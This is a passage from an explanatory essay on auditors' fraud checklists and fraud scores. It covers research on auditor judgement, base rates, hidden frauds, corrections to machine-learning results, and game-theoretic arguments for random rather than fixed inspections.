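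This can happen when people judge by resemblance. An auditor compares the client with a mental picture of a typical fraudulent company, and facts that match the picture increase suspicion. A strong, independent board doesn't match and rightly reduces suspicion. The dropped holiday doesn't match either, so an auditor who only asks whether each fact fits the picture will become less suspicious because of it too. Wood predicted that a checklist would make this worse, because a list of red flags is in effect a written description of the typical fraud.

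The 140 auditors in the experiment came from the four largest audit firms and averaged just over three years' experience. Each read about a fictional publisher of college textbooks. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended heavily on aggressive sales goals, and the chief executive's relatives held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers received fixed salaries, and six of the seven directors were outsiders. Half the auditors read a version that also included six irrelevant facts, such as the dropped holiday and a cut in local property tax. Wood had chosen these facts by asking nine partners and managers which items would not affect their assessment of fraud risk. About half the auditors also had a 19-item checklist to fill in as they read.

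The auditors then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). The table shows the average ratings.

| Company and evidence | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| High risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |

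The irrelevant facts lowered the ratings given by auditors with the checklist by an average of 0.63 points across the two companies. Ratings from auditors without it rose by 0.15 points, a change small enough to be chance. Wood concluded that the checklist increased dilution and impaired auditors' judgement.

The evidence for dilution is fairly weak. The difference between the two groups was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The drop among checklist users was not significant at the 5% level for either company on its own. Auditors without a checklist showed no dilution, although earlier experiments had found it in unaided auditors.

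The averages also suggest that the checklist helped auditors distinguish the two companies. With only relevant facts, checklist users rated the high-risk company 1.42 points above the low-risk one, while the other auditors rated it 0.46 points above. With irrelevant facts added, the gaps were 1.68 and 1.23 points respectively. Each average comes from only 15 to 20 auditors, so the checklist users' advantage could be chance, but it counts against the view that the checklist simply made judgement worse. For the high-risk company, irrelevant facts removed the extra suspicion that the checklist had produced, so its users gave about the same ratings as the other auditors.

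Real audit files contain far more irrelevant material than Wood's case, which auditors finished in less than half an hour. Experience may help auditors ignore such material. In a 1999 experiment by Shelton, cited by Wood, irrelevant facts diluted the judgements of auditors at the level Wood studied, but not those of partners and experienced managers. But at several of the largest firms, the less experienced auditors usually complete the fraud checklist and propose the first rating. Wood suggests that they should fill in the checklist and leave the rating to a manager, or that the firm should calculate the rating from the ticks.

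### Unticked boxes and missing items

Irrelevant items on a checklist can cause a similar problem to irrelevant facts in the evidence. Wood's list covered bankruptcy, interest rates and rapid changes in the industry, among other things, and deliberately included items that did not apply to the publisher. Most boxes on a long general list will stay unticked at almost any company, including a fraudulent one, so an auditor may feel reassured by "no" answers to items that were never likely to get a "yes".

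An unticked box should be more reassuring when the sign is common in frauds. Each informative sign in the ten-item example is present in half of all frauds, so its absence lowers the chance of fraud from 5% to about 2.8%. Another sign might be present in only 10% of frauds and 2% of honest companies. Finding it would be just as informative, because it is also five times as likely in a fraud as in an honest company. But its absence lowers the chance only from 5% to 4.6%, because nine out of ten frauds don't have it either. Forged bank confirmations are probably a sign of this kind, so finding none provides very little reassurance, even though finding one is alarming.

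A simple score treats the two unticked boxes alike. A proper weighted score needs one number for a yes and another for a no on each item, and for many of the best signs the number for a no will be close to zero.

People also tend to overlook what a list leaves out, a bias known as omission neglect. In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with a final branch for all other problems. For some, the diagram omitted several major causes. The "other" branch then had to cover those causes too, but people's estimates of its probability rose far less than they should have. Car mechanics made much the same mistake.

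Auditors face this problem whenever a company commits a type of fraud that isn't on their checklist. Suppose 5% of companies commit fraud, and a checklist catches every fraud of the types it covers and never flags an honest company, but those types make up only half of all frauds. A company with no ticks would still have a 2.6% chance of fraud, though an auditor who forgot about the uncovered types would put the chance at zero.

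Working in a group might help, because colleagues may think of something the list omits. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) found that groups using a decision aid (such as a checklist or scoring model) with fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on the aid less. This favours checklists, at least for auditors who treat them as the start of a discussion. It also lends some support to the US standard's requirement that audit teams discuss how a fraud could happen.

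### Statistical models against auditors

The experiments by Pincus and by Asare and Wright left auditors to combine the signs themselves. Results are better when a model does it. Bell and Carcello (2000), in *A decision aid for assessing the likelihood of fraudulent financial reporting*, built a logistic regression from 77 audits with fraud and 305 without. They started with a larger set of risk factors and kept those that helped to distinguish the two groups:

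- a weak internal control environment
- rapid company growth
- inadequate or inconsistent profitability relative to other companies
- undue emphasis by management on meeting earnings projections
- managers who lied to the auditors or were overly evasive
- whether the company was publicly or privately owned
- a weak control environment combined with an aggressive attitude to financial reporting

The last item is an interaction, which lets the model weight a combination of signs differently from the sum of their separate weights. For example, poor controls may matter much more when managers are eager to exploit them, and a count of signs cannot represent that difference.

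The model assessed risk significantly more accurately than practising auditors on the 77 frauds, but the difference between them on the honest companies was not significant. It therefore improved fraud detection without a clear increase in false alarms, as a better method of combining signs should.

The data probably made the model look more accurate than it was. Tseng and Chang note that the frauds came from the 1989 survey by Loebbecke and colleagues, while the honest cases came from a different period. As in the 1986 study, the partners already knew about the frauds when they answered, which may have shaped their answers on points such as whether managers had lied. The researchers who first modelled these cases split them at random, using one part to estimate the weights and the other to test them. This is a good protection against weights that fit only the original sample, but not against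 hindsight, which would affect both parts equally.

The probabilities would also need adjusting before anyone used them, because a fifth of the sample were frauds. Where the base rate is 2%, a company that such a model rates at 50% would have only about a 7% chance of fraud. The adjustment would not change the ranking of companies.

Tseng and Chang repeated the comparison in Taiwan with a newer set of risk factors. Their model judged both honest and fraudulent companies better than auditors did, whether the auditors had used a checklist or no aid. The researchers asked auditors about audits from up to ten years earlier, so hindsight may have helped this model too. Still, two studies in different countries reached the same main result.

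A model's mathematical form may matter less than having a consistent rule. *Rule based fuzzy reasoning system for assessing the risk of management fraud* (1997) took the significant red flags from the earlier work on the American cases and combined them with if-then rules instead of a regression. Its results were similar to those of the statistical models on the same fraud data.

Any model of this kind needs dozens of known frauds and a comparable set of honest companies, and few other fields have comparable data. An inspector without such data could assign rough weights by judgement, giving several points to a sign that is rare among honest organisations and none to one that is common everywhere. This would avoid the worst errors of simply counting signs, but nobody would know how accurate the total was until there were enough cases to test it.

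### Telling auditors to look for one cue

Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, instead directed auditors' attention to a single sign. Thirty-one auditors, with an average of 24 years' experience, each assessed four companies using basic financial statements and an excerpt from a call in which the chief executive answered analysts' questions. The companies came from a set of ten, five of which had later corrected their accounts in circumstances that pointed to fraud. All the auditors were told that a chief executive's words and manner can help reveal deception. Half were also told about a specific cue, the discomfort people feel when they say something they know to be untrue.

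The researchers discarded three judgements because the auditor already knew of problems at the company, which left 121. Auditors who knew about the cue correctly judged 70% of the fraudulent companies, compared with 43% for the other auditors. For honest companies, the figures were 72% and 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Taken at face value, these figures show that auditors became more suspicious in general and somewhat better at detecting fraud. The instruction raised the share of fraudulent companies they suspected from 43% to 70%, and the share of honest ones from 17% to 28%. With or without it, they were about two and a half times as likely to suspect a fraudulent company as an honest one, so their suspicion was equally strong evidence of fraud. But the instructed auditors missed far fewer frauds, which made their all-clear more reliable. Among 1,000 companies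 of which 50 were frauds, they would catch about 14 more frauds and wrongly suspect about 105 more honest companies. An audit firm would have to decide whether catching the additional frauds justified the extra work.

Other results suggest that the instruction did more than raise suspicion. Hobson and colleagues also asked the auditors to describe each red flag they noticed. For fraudulent companies, instructed auditors wrote an average of 361 characters and the others wrote 255. For honest companies, both groups wrote about 170. The instructed auditors also identified sentences about the subject of the fraud more accurately, which would help them decide which accounts to examine.

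However, the conditions favoured the cue. The researchers chose eight of the ten companies so that the chief executives of the fraudulent ones showed clearly more vocal signs of discomfort than those of the honest ones, and told the auditors that half of the companies in the set were fraudulent. Auditors who expect nearly every client to be honest may need more than one instruction to overcome that expectation.

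Hobson and colleagues argue that experienced auditors can often see signs of fraud but have learned to explain them away, because an unfounded suspicion takes up their time, strains relations with the client and earns them no reward. If this is right, a longer checklist won't help much, because it adds more signs to explain away. A single clear instruction makes one sign harder to dismiss. Chui (2010), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets*, found some support for another approach, which is to prompt people to think like fraud specialists, who ask whether recorded events really happened. In an experiment with 85 accounting students, this prompt improved their assessments of fraud risk.

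### Getting auditors to use the score

Even a good scoring method helps only if auditors use it. In Tseng and Chang's study, 88% of the auditors doubted the statistical model and said they would rather use checklists or their own experience, although the model had outperformed both.

Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared auditors who assessed fraud risk unaided, with a checklist, with a statistical model's risk estimate, or with an expert system, a program designed to involve the auditor in reaching the assessment. Auditors who saw the model's estimate distinguished between levels of fraud risk better than those with a checklist or no aid. Those with the expert system did better still and chose more consistent audit actions. Hayes adds that the checklist had no rule for combining its items, and that Eining and colleagues credited the expert system's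 success to its users' greater willingness to rely on its output.

Auditors also seem more willing to accept a rule that they can check. Hayes describes a 1998 experiment by Davis on a different audit question, whether a company was likely to stay in business. The auditors ignored a statistical model but gave some weight to a checklist with a simple rule for combining the answers. A points system that auditors can add up by hand may therefore work better than a more accurate model that they don't trust.

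Auditors who are required to use a formula may also choose its inputs to get the answer they want. In a 1990 study that Hayes reviews, Kachelmeier and Messier required auditors to use a formula to decide how many items of stock to check. The auditors settled on a number first, then chose inputs that produced it. Auditors can manipulate a fraud score in the same way, because many of its inputs are judgements, such as whether a manager was "overly evasive". An auditor who has already decided that the client is honest can leave that box unticked. Wood's proposal to have one person complete the list and another assess the risk would make this harder, provided that the first person doesn't know which answer the second wants.

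## Measuring what a list catches and misses

Researchers test a checklist by applying it to known frauds and to companies that nobody suspects. They then sort the results into four groups.

| | Fraud | No fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Hits | False alarms |
| Not flagged | Misses | Correct all-clears |

Three measures follow from this table:

- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct all-clears)
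- share of flags that are right = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

The hit rate uses only the fraud column and the false-alarm rate uses only the non-fraud column, so neither depends on how common fraud is. The share of flags that are correct uses both columns, and it falls sharply as fraud becomes rarer. One example is a list with a 70% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, applied to 1,000 companies.

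| | 100 frauds in 1,000 | 10 frauds in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70 | 7 |
| Misses | 30 | 3 |
| False alarms | 180 | 198 |
| Correct all-clears | 720 | 792 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 3% |

The list catches seven in ten frauds whether there are 100 frauds or 10. But if an investigator follows up every flag, more than one in four will lead to a fraud when there are 100, and about one in 29 when there are 10.

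Both base rates are plausible for American companies, depending on what counts as fraud. Walker (2021), in *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, found SEC enforcement actions over false accounts in 0.84% of company-years (one company in one year) between 1980 and 2012. The estimate described below, which includes undetected fraud, is about 10% of large companies in an average year.

Studies that include about as many fraudulent companies as honest ones make a list's flags look much more reliable than they would be in practice. If half the companies were frauds, 78% of this list's flags would be right, but if one in 200 were, fewer than 2% would be right. Bell and Carcello's sample has a milder form of the same problem.

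Overall accuracy, the share of all companies that a list classifies correctly, is even more misleading. With 10 frauds among 1,000 companies, the list in the example classifies 799 correctly, or 80%. A list that never flagged a company would classify 990 correctly, or 99%, while catching no frauds.

A list that produces a score also needs a cut-off above which a company is flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more frauds but raises more false alarms, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same cut-off. Many studies avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest company. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Walker objects that this measure gives credit for correctly ranking the least suspicious companies, which nobody would investigate anyway.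 He prefers to measure what share of the highest-scoring companies are frauds. That suits an investigator with little time, but a list can do well on this measure while missing nearly every fraud.

### Frauds that nobody has found

A researcher can count misses only among frauds that have come to light. If investigators catch fraud at 3% of companies, the true rate could be 3%, with every case caught, or 30%, with one in ten caught. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to tell these possibilities apart.

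Andersen audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in October 2001, and about a fifth of all large listed US companies. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to uncover any fraud they had inherited. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched Andersen's former clients for the next Enron. Other companies received less of this scrutiny.

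The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took 353 companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 and 2,404 that it had not, all with more than $750 million in assets.
2. They counted cases of misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The new scrutiny could not have deterred these cases, because they had already begun.
3. They assumed that misconduct had been equally common in both groups and that the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients.
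4. They divided the rate of exposed misconduct at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

For example, if close examination finds fraud at 6% of the companies examined, the second assumption implies that it found every fraud in that group. By the first assumption, 6% of the other companies committed fraud too. If ordinary scrutiny exposes fraud at only 2% of all those other companies, it finds one fraud in three.

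The researchers repeated the calculation for four kinds of misconduct. The case counts below follow from their published totals and ratios.

| Kind of misconduct | Andersen's former clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
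| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement actions over accounts | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most, because new auditors were well placed to find these problems. An auditor could easily miss some of the problems behind the lawsuits. Shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's, for example, sued because it had not disclosed that it was fixing prices. Combining the auditor-exposed frauds with the corrected accounts gives a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), and combining all four measures gives 0.38.

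The first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, held up fairly well. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, they were no more likely than other companies to misreport. The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The ratio between the two groups was 0.98 for SEC actions and 1.12 for corrected accounts, both close to the ratio of 1 expected if the groups were equally honest. The ratio for lawsuits was 0.63, which is less reassuring, though not significantly different from 1.

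The second assumption is almost certainly false, since even a suspicious new auditor misses some frauds. This means the true detection rate is lower than the estimated one-third, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

Other weaknesses could push the true rate the other way. The best estimate rests mostly on corrected accounts, because there were 168 of them and only 21 frauds exposed by auditors. Even an accounting mistake that is more than clerical can be honest. A nervous new auditor might also have insisted on corrections that the old one would reasonably have let pass, which would make ordinary detection look worse than it was. Removing communications and transport companies raised the figure for auditor-exposed fraud from 0.29 to 0.59, whereas the figure for corrected accounts stayed between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the researchers removed. One-third is therefore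 a reasonable estimate for serious misstatements at large companies, but less certain for deliberate fraud.

In an average year, 3.4% of large companies are committing securities fraud that eventually comes to light. Adjusting for this detection rate raises the estimate to about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Most of the detected cases ended in settlements, so strictly they are alleged frauds. Other methods tend to give higher figures. A survey of 169 finance chiefs put the share of companies that misrepresent their performance at 18%. A statistical model by Zakolyukina, which also covers milder manipulation, suggests that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected.

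### What undetected frauds do to the hit rate

Suppose there are 100 frauds, 33 of them known, and a list flags 70% of the known frauds but only 30% of the others.

| | Known frauds | Unknown frauds | All frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Share flagged | 70% | 30% | 43% |
| Hits | 23 | 20 | 43 |
| Misses | 10 | 47 | 57 |

This list misses more frauds than it catches, but a researcher who tested it on the known cases would report that it catches more than twice as many as it misses. To reach 50 hits, it would have to flag 27 of the 67 unknown frauds, or just over 40%. That share would be 44% if the true detection rate were 0.24, and 34% if it were 0.45.

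The 30% in this example is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure directly. It is probably lower than the rate for known frauds, because list makers draw their signs from frauds that came to light, and auditors and regulators look for those same signs. A fraud that shows many of them is more likely to be caught, and one that stays hidden may do so because it shows few. But some frauds probably stay hidden only because nobody looked, and a list might flag these just as often as the known ones. Dyck and colleagues found evidence of this at smaller companies, where lawyers have less to gain from suing. They estimated that only 29% of securities fraud at these companies came to light, compared with 47% at large ones.

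How frauds come to light also affects which ones can inform a list. The newest ACFE survey covers cases that investigators closed between January 2024 and September 2025, according to PBMares (2026). Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds and external audits no more than about 3%. CFO Brew's *employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the second most common source, which puts internal audit at around 15%. In an older edition reported by The American Genius, organisations discovered more than twice as many frauds by accident (7%) as through external audits (3%).

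Employees supplied 55% of the tips in the newest survey, customers 21% and vendors 11%, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Roughly a quarter of detected frauds came to light because an employee reported them. Known cases will therefore tend to over-represent frauds that many employees can see or that cost customers or vendors money. Fewer people are likely to notice and report a finance director who, acting alone, alters one estimate at the end of the year, so a list drawn from known cases may contain few signs of this kind of fraud.

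Undetected fraud also makes a list appear to raise more false alarms than it does. If the 100 frauds from the example are among 1,000 companies, and the list flags 20% of the 900 honest ones, it will flag 180 honest companies and 43 frauds, or 223 companies in all. A researcher who knows of only 33 frauds will count 23 of those flags as right, or 10%. In fact, 43 are right, or 19%, because 20 of the apparent false alarms are frauds that nobody has found. A test on known cases can therefore overstate both how well a list finds fraud and how often it accuses honest companies.

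Researchers could narrow this uncertainty by testing lists on the misconduct that emerged at Andersen's former clients. By the estimate above, about two-thirds of it would normally have stayed hidden. The sample would be small, but it would include the kind of fraud that ordinary tests leave out. Examples of similarly hidden misconduct at AI developers would also be the hardest to obtain.

### Testing fraud scores on later years

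The best-known statistical lists use figures from companies' published accounts, so researchers can apply them to thousands of companies without access to audit files. Messod Beneish's M-score, published in 1999, combines eight measures, including sales growth, a rise in customers' unpaid bills relative to sales, and accruals (the part of profit not yet received as cash). A score above −2.22 marks a company as a likely manipulator. If nothing else changes, sales growth of 50% raises the score by about 0.45 points compared with flat sales. Accruals equal to 10% of total assets add about 0.47.

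Patricia Dechow and colleagues published the F-score in 2011. It uses a logistic regression with seven variables, estimated from a much larger set of SEC cases. A score of 1 means average risk, and they treated a score above 1.4 as a strong warning. But in data for 1998 to 2000, Dyck and colleagues found that 41% of the large companies Andersen did not audit scored above 1.4. Even if one in ten of those companies was committing fraud and all of the fraudulent ones were flagged, about three-quarters of the flags would have been wrong.

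Researchers should test a score on years they did not use to build it, because a formula can fit chance patterns in old data and then fail on new companies. Dyck and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which a model based on the M-score caught 71% of the most important accounting violations outside its original sample. That hit rate is impressive, but prominent scandals are probably easier to catch than ordinary frauds, and the figure does not measure false alarms.

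#### A correction to a machine-learning result

Machine learning seemed to offer a large improvement. In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 28 raw figures from company accounts instead of the ratios that earlier scores used. They tested it on the years 2003 to 2008. The 1% of companies that the model rated riskiest each year included 16 frauds, compared with 9 for the older logistic model behind the F-score.

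A fraud that lasts several years can put the same company in both the training data and the test data. A flexible model may then recognise the company without having learned anything general about fraud. Bao and colleagues described this problem and tried to prevent it by relabelling such frauds as honest in the training data. But Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the 413 SEC cases had two identification numbers each, so the program treated each case as two frauds. One was the case against Delphi Corporation, which covered 2000 to 2004. The early years of the fraud were still labelled as fraud in the training data, and the later years were in the test data.

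When Walker restored the original numbers, the hits fell from 16 to 9. The share of flags that were right fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, slightly below the older model's 2.6%.

Bao and colleagues defended their conclusions in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*, but in August 2022 they published an erratum. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, compared the original and corrected figures. After the correction, the new model had 10 hits to the older model's 8. It was 13% worse than the older model on the measure of ranking quality where it had originally been 75% better, but it was still about 8% better on the area under the curve. Gow argued that some form of retraction seemed appropriate, but left open whether the journal should republish a corrected version. In the erratum, Bao and colleagues attributed the problem to an error in the program code. Walker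 (2022), in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, disputes this because the mislabelled cases were in the dataset.

Timing also affected the results. Someone using a model in early 2005 to examine the 2004 accounts could have trained it only on frauds that the SEC had already acted against. Walker found that the SEC acted, on average, four years after the year of the false accounts. Bao and colleagues left a gap of only two years because the first news of a fraud takes roughly that long to emerge. But the model learned from cases that ended in SEC action, and nobody can tell from the first news which cases those will be. Lengthening the gap to four years cut the published 16 hits to 8, and correcting the 17 cases as well left only 4.

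#### Twenty years of tests

Six years and a few hits are not enough to rank models reliably, so Walker compared several models for every year from 1993 to 2012, leaving a four-year gap whenever a model needed retraining. The machine-learning model in the table is his own and uses many financial ratios. The sales-growth method ranks companies by how fast their sales grew over four years. The digit test relies on Benford's law, which describes a pattern in the first digits of many sets of figures, on the theory that invented numbers break the pattern.

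The table shows what each method caught when it flagged the riskiest 10% of companies each year. The hit rates are approximate and assume about 830 known cases, as Walker's base rates imply. A fraud that lasted three years counts as three cases.

| Method | Known cases caught | Hit rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on financial ratios | 190 | 23% | 2.5% |
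| F-score | 180 | 22% | 2.4% |
| Four-year sales growth | 175 | 21% | 2.3% |
| M-score | 123 | 15% | 1.6% |
| Digit test | 90 | 11% | 1.2% |
| Picking at random | about 83 | 10% | 1.1% |

The best methods found about twice as many cases as chance would, but still missed more than three-quarters of all cases. Even the machine-learning model raised about 39 false alarms for each case it caught. Narrowing the search to the riskiest 1% of companies raised the share of correct flags to 3.5% for both the machine-learning model and the F-score, but each then caught only 27 cases in 20 years, about 3% of the total.

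The methods also flagged different companies. An investigator who examined every company that the machine-learning model, the F-score or the sales ranking put in its riskiest tenth would have caught 394 cases, about 47% of the known cases. That search would have covered nearly a quarter of all companies, and about 98% of the flags would have been wrong.

Some of these results may overstate how well the older scores work. The F-score is based on data from much the same period as Walker's first ten years, so only 2003 to 2012 provides a fairly clean test. In those years the F-score still did about twice as well as chance. The M-score did not do significantly better than chance, although many financial analysts still learn it in their professional training.

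The digit test did no better than chance in either decade. Its inventors had reported in 2015 that it could predict serious misstatements, and their paper won an industry award. Walker's *Compared to What?* (2022) criticises that claim in detail. The digit test's record and the correction to Bao and colleagues' paper are good reasons to wait for an independent test on later years before relying on a new method.

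All of these tests define fraud as a case that drew an SEC action, although the SEC pursues only some frauds. Between 2001 and 2014 it issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, compared with 220 shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud. Gow points out that no release was aimed specifically at Enron, perhaps because the company went bankrupt so soon after its fraud came out. A dataset of this kind could therefore count Enron as an honest company. Bao and colleagues ended their test in 2008 because the SEC brought fewer accounting cases from about 2009, which probably left more frauds undetected in the later data. A score tested on those years may look worse because some frauds it correctly flagged were never confirmed.

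### Whether the false alarms are worth it

Beneish and Vorst (2021), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven models by weighing the benefit of each hit against the cost of the accompanying false alarms. Even the best models raised more than 100 false alarms per hit. That ratio is worse than in Walker's test, but it depends heavily on the cut-off and on how rare fraud is in the sample. At 100 to one, using a model pays only if catching a fraud is worth more than 100 times what a false alarm costs.

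Beneish and Vorst concluded that all seven models were too expensive for auditors to use, even on companies more likely to misreport. Several could be worth the cost to a regulator, because it can start only a limited number of investigations and a wrongly suspected company loses relatively little market value. For investors, only the M-score and the F-score at higher cut-offs had a net benefit.

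According to the Kelley School of Business, newer models caught nearly twice as large a share of frauds as the M-score but raised many more false alarms. Beneish, who teaches there, invented the M-score, so he was comparing his own model with its rivals. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An investor who avoids an honest company gives up one of many possible investments. An auditor has to do extra work on every client that a model flags, and may have to explain the suspicion to the client.

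### Comparing a company with its industry

In Walker's test, a sales ranking that takes minutes to calculate did almost as well as a model with a large set of ratios. This fits NC State's description of a 2024 study by Joseph Brazel, Keith Jones and Qiyang Lian. The researchers surveyed 30 auditors about the benchmarks they use to decide whether a client's figures look odd, then tested those benchmarks on 429 frauds that the SEC documented between 1994 and 2014 and on listed companies that had not committed fraud.

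The auditors relied most on the client's figures for the previous year and on relationships within its current accounts, such as costs as a share of sales. Neither benchmark was a good indicator of fraud, and in some years they did not work at all. Industry data, cash flows and non-financial measures (such as the number of employees or stores) were better indicators. The best was the gap between a company's revenue growth and its industry's.

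Suppose a company reports that its sales rose by 3%, after 4% the year before. An auditor who compares only the two years will see nothing unusual, but the figure needs an explanation if sales across the industry fell by 15%. Brazel and his colleagues found that this was a common pattern. When revenue fell across an industry, some companies falsified their accounts to avoid reporting a fall of their own.

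Walker's ranking and the industry comparison are not fully independent evidence, because both use SEC cases from overlapping years. They also measure different things, since a company can grow quickly in an industry that is growing just as fast. The industry comparison has an advantage whichever cases are used, because a manager may have falsified both this year's and last year's accounts to keep them consistent, but has much less control over what competitors report.

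## When managers know what is on the list

Tests on past frauds show how well a list works if managers do not change their behaviour in response to it. But a dishonest manager can read a published list and remove the warning signs it lists while continuing the fraud, or move the fraud somewhere the list does not cover.

For example, the M-score rises when customers' unpaid bills grow faster than sales, which often happens when a company invents sales that nobody will pay for. A manager who knows this can record the invented sales as paid and forge the bank balance to match. This lowers the score, even though the accounts are now more false. The M-score may have done poorly in the later years of Walker's test because managers had learned to avoid its warning signs, but changes in business and accounting rules could also explain the decline.

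Managers who know what is on the list can sometimes get around it just by leaving a transaction out of the accounts. If a company doesn't record a €2 million bill from a supplier, its profit is €2 million too high, and there is no forged document for an auditor to find. *Error or Fraud* (2020) describes experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. The managers chose to omit a transaction rather than record it wrongly, and they also left critical information out of supporting documents. According to the American Accounting Association, the auditors saw omissions as less intentional than misstatements made by an explicit action, and responded to them less sceptically. A list mostly of forged papers and false entries would therefore miss the kind of fraud these managers preferred.

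Fixed audit procedures have the same weakness. The IAASB requires auditors to test accounting entries made at the end of the reporting period. A manager who knows this can spread false entries over earlier months, so auditors must also decide whether to test entries from the rest of the year. The IAASB also tells auditors to treat management override of controls as a risk at every company, whatever their own assessment, because managers do it in unpredictable ways.

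### What the manager expects the auditor to do

*Using Game Theory and Strategic Reasoning Concepts to Prevent and Detect Fraud* (Wilks and Zimbelman, 2004) reviews research from game theory, psychology and auditing. It proposes changes to audit standards to help auditors reason strategically, which means considering what the manager expects and how he will respond.

The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* describes three levels of reasoning by auditors. With zero-order reasoning, they follow standard procedures and try to complete the audit efficiently. They might count the stock at a company's three largest warehouses every year because that covers the most stock for the least travel. With first-order reasoning, they consider how a manager might falsify the accounts, and open some boxes to see whether they are empty. With second-order reasoning,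 they realise that the manager expects them at the large warehouses and would record any invented stock at the small ones, so they visit some of those too.

A manager can also anticipate which warehouses the auditor will choose, so no fixed choice is safe for long. A simple game shows why. Suppose an extra check costs the auditor €10,000 and always finds any fraud, while a missed fraud costs the auditor €200,000 in legal claims. The check is worth running if the chance of fraud is above 5%. The manager would gain €100,000 from an undetected fraud and lose €400,000 from a detected one, so fraud pays if the chance of a check is below 20%.

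If the manager expects the check, he stays honest and the auditor has wasted €10,000. If the auditor then drops the check, fraud becomes profitable again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, the auditor runs the check at random 20% of the time and the manager commits fraud 5% of the time.

Now suppose that missing a fraud costs €1 million. The check is worth running at any risk above 1%, so an auditor who puts the risk at 0.5% when it is really 1.5% makes the wrong decision. Bloomfield studied this kind of sensitivity through laboratory experiments in *Strategic Dependence and the Assessment of Fraud Risk* (1997). People playing auditors had more trouble assessing fraud risk when their best strategy depended heavily on the assessment. They had particular trouble when the auditor faced high legal liability and the company had strong internal controls.

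Bloomfield concluded that equilibrium analyses, which assume that auditors assess risk accurately, probably predict behaviour poorly in these settings. The example shows why predictable checks lose value, but real auditors and managers would probably not settle at 20% and 5%.

In this game, a larger penalty for the manager would not reduce fraud in equilibrium, because the auditor could deter him with fewer checks. Fraud becomes rarer only if the auditor has more reason to look for it. *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2019) reaches a related conclusion with a game in which the client can offer the auditor a bribe. The penalty for fraud has to outweigh the gain, but beyond that its size is not critical. It matters more that the auditor's reward for exposing fraud, such as the higher fees that a good reputation brings, is at least as large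 as the bribe.

### Ten places to hide a problem

Suppose a company has ten places where a manager could hide a problem, and an inspector has time to check eight. If the inspector publishes a list of eight places and always checks those, every manager who has read the list will hide problems in the other two, and the inspector will find none of those problems. If the inspector instead draws eight of the ten at random each time, there is an 80% chance that the inspector will check whichever place a manager picks.

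Managers who haven't read the list may well hide problems in the obvious places, so a fixed list works better against them. The table assumes that 95% of these managers choose one of the eight listed places.

| Managers who know the list | Found by the fixed list | Found by a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 80% |
| Half | 48% | 80% |
| None | 95% | 80% |

On these figures, the fixed list finds more problems than a random draw only if at least 85% of the managers with something to hide don't know what is on it. A random draw also makes it harder to hide a problem for long. A manager who leaves a problem in the same place has less than a 1% chance (0.2³) of escaping three annual random inspections, but could escape indefinitely if the list were fixed and he knew what was on it.

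The example assumes that a check always finds any problem that is there. If checks succeed only 90% of the time, the random draw finds 72%. It also assumes that all ten places are equally useful to the manager, that they cost the same to check, and that he learns the result of the draw too late to move anything. An inspector who has to announce visits a week ahead may lose much of the benefit. And no draw will find a problem hidden in an eleventh place that the inspector hasn't thought of.

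### Prompting auditors to think ahead

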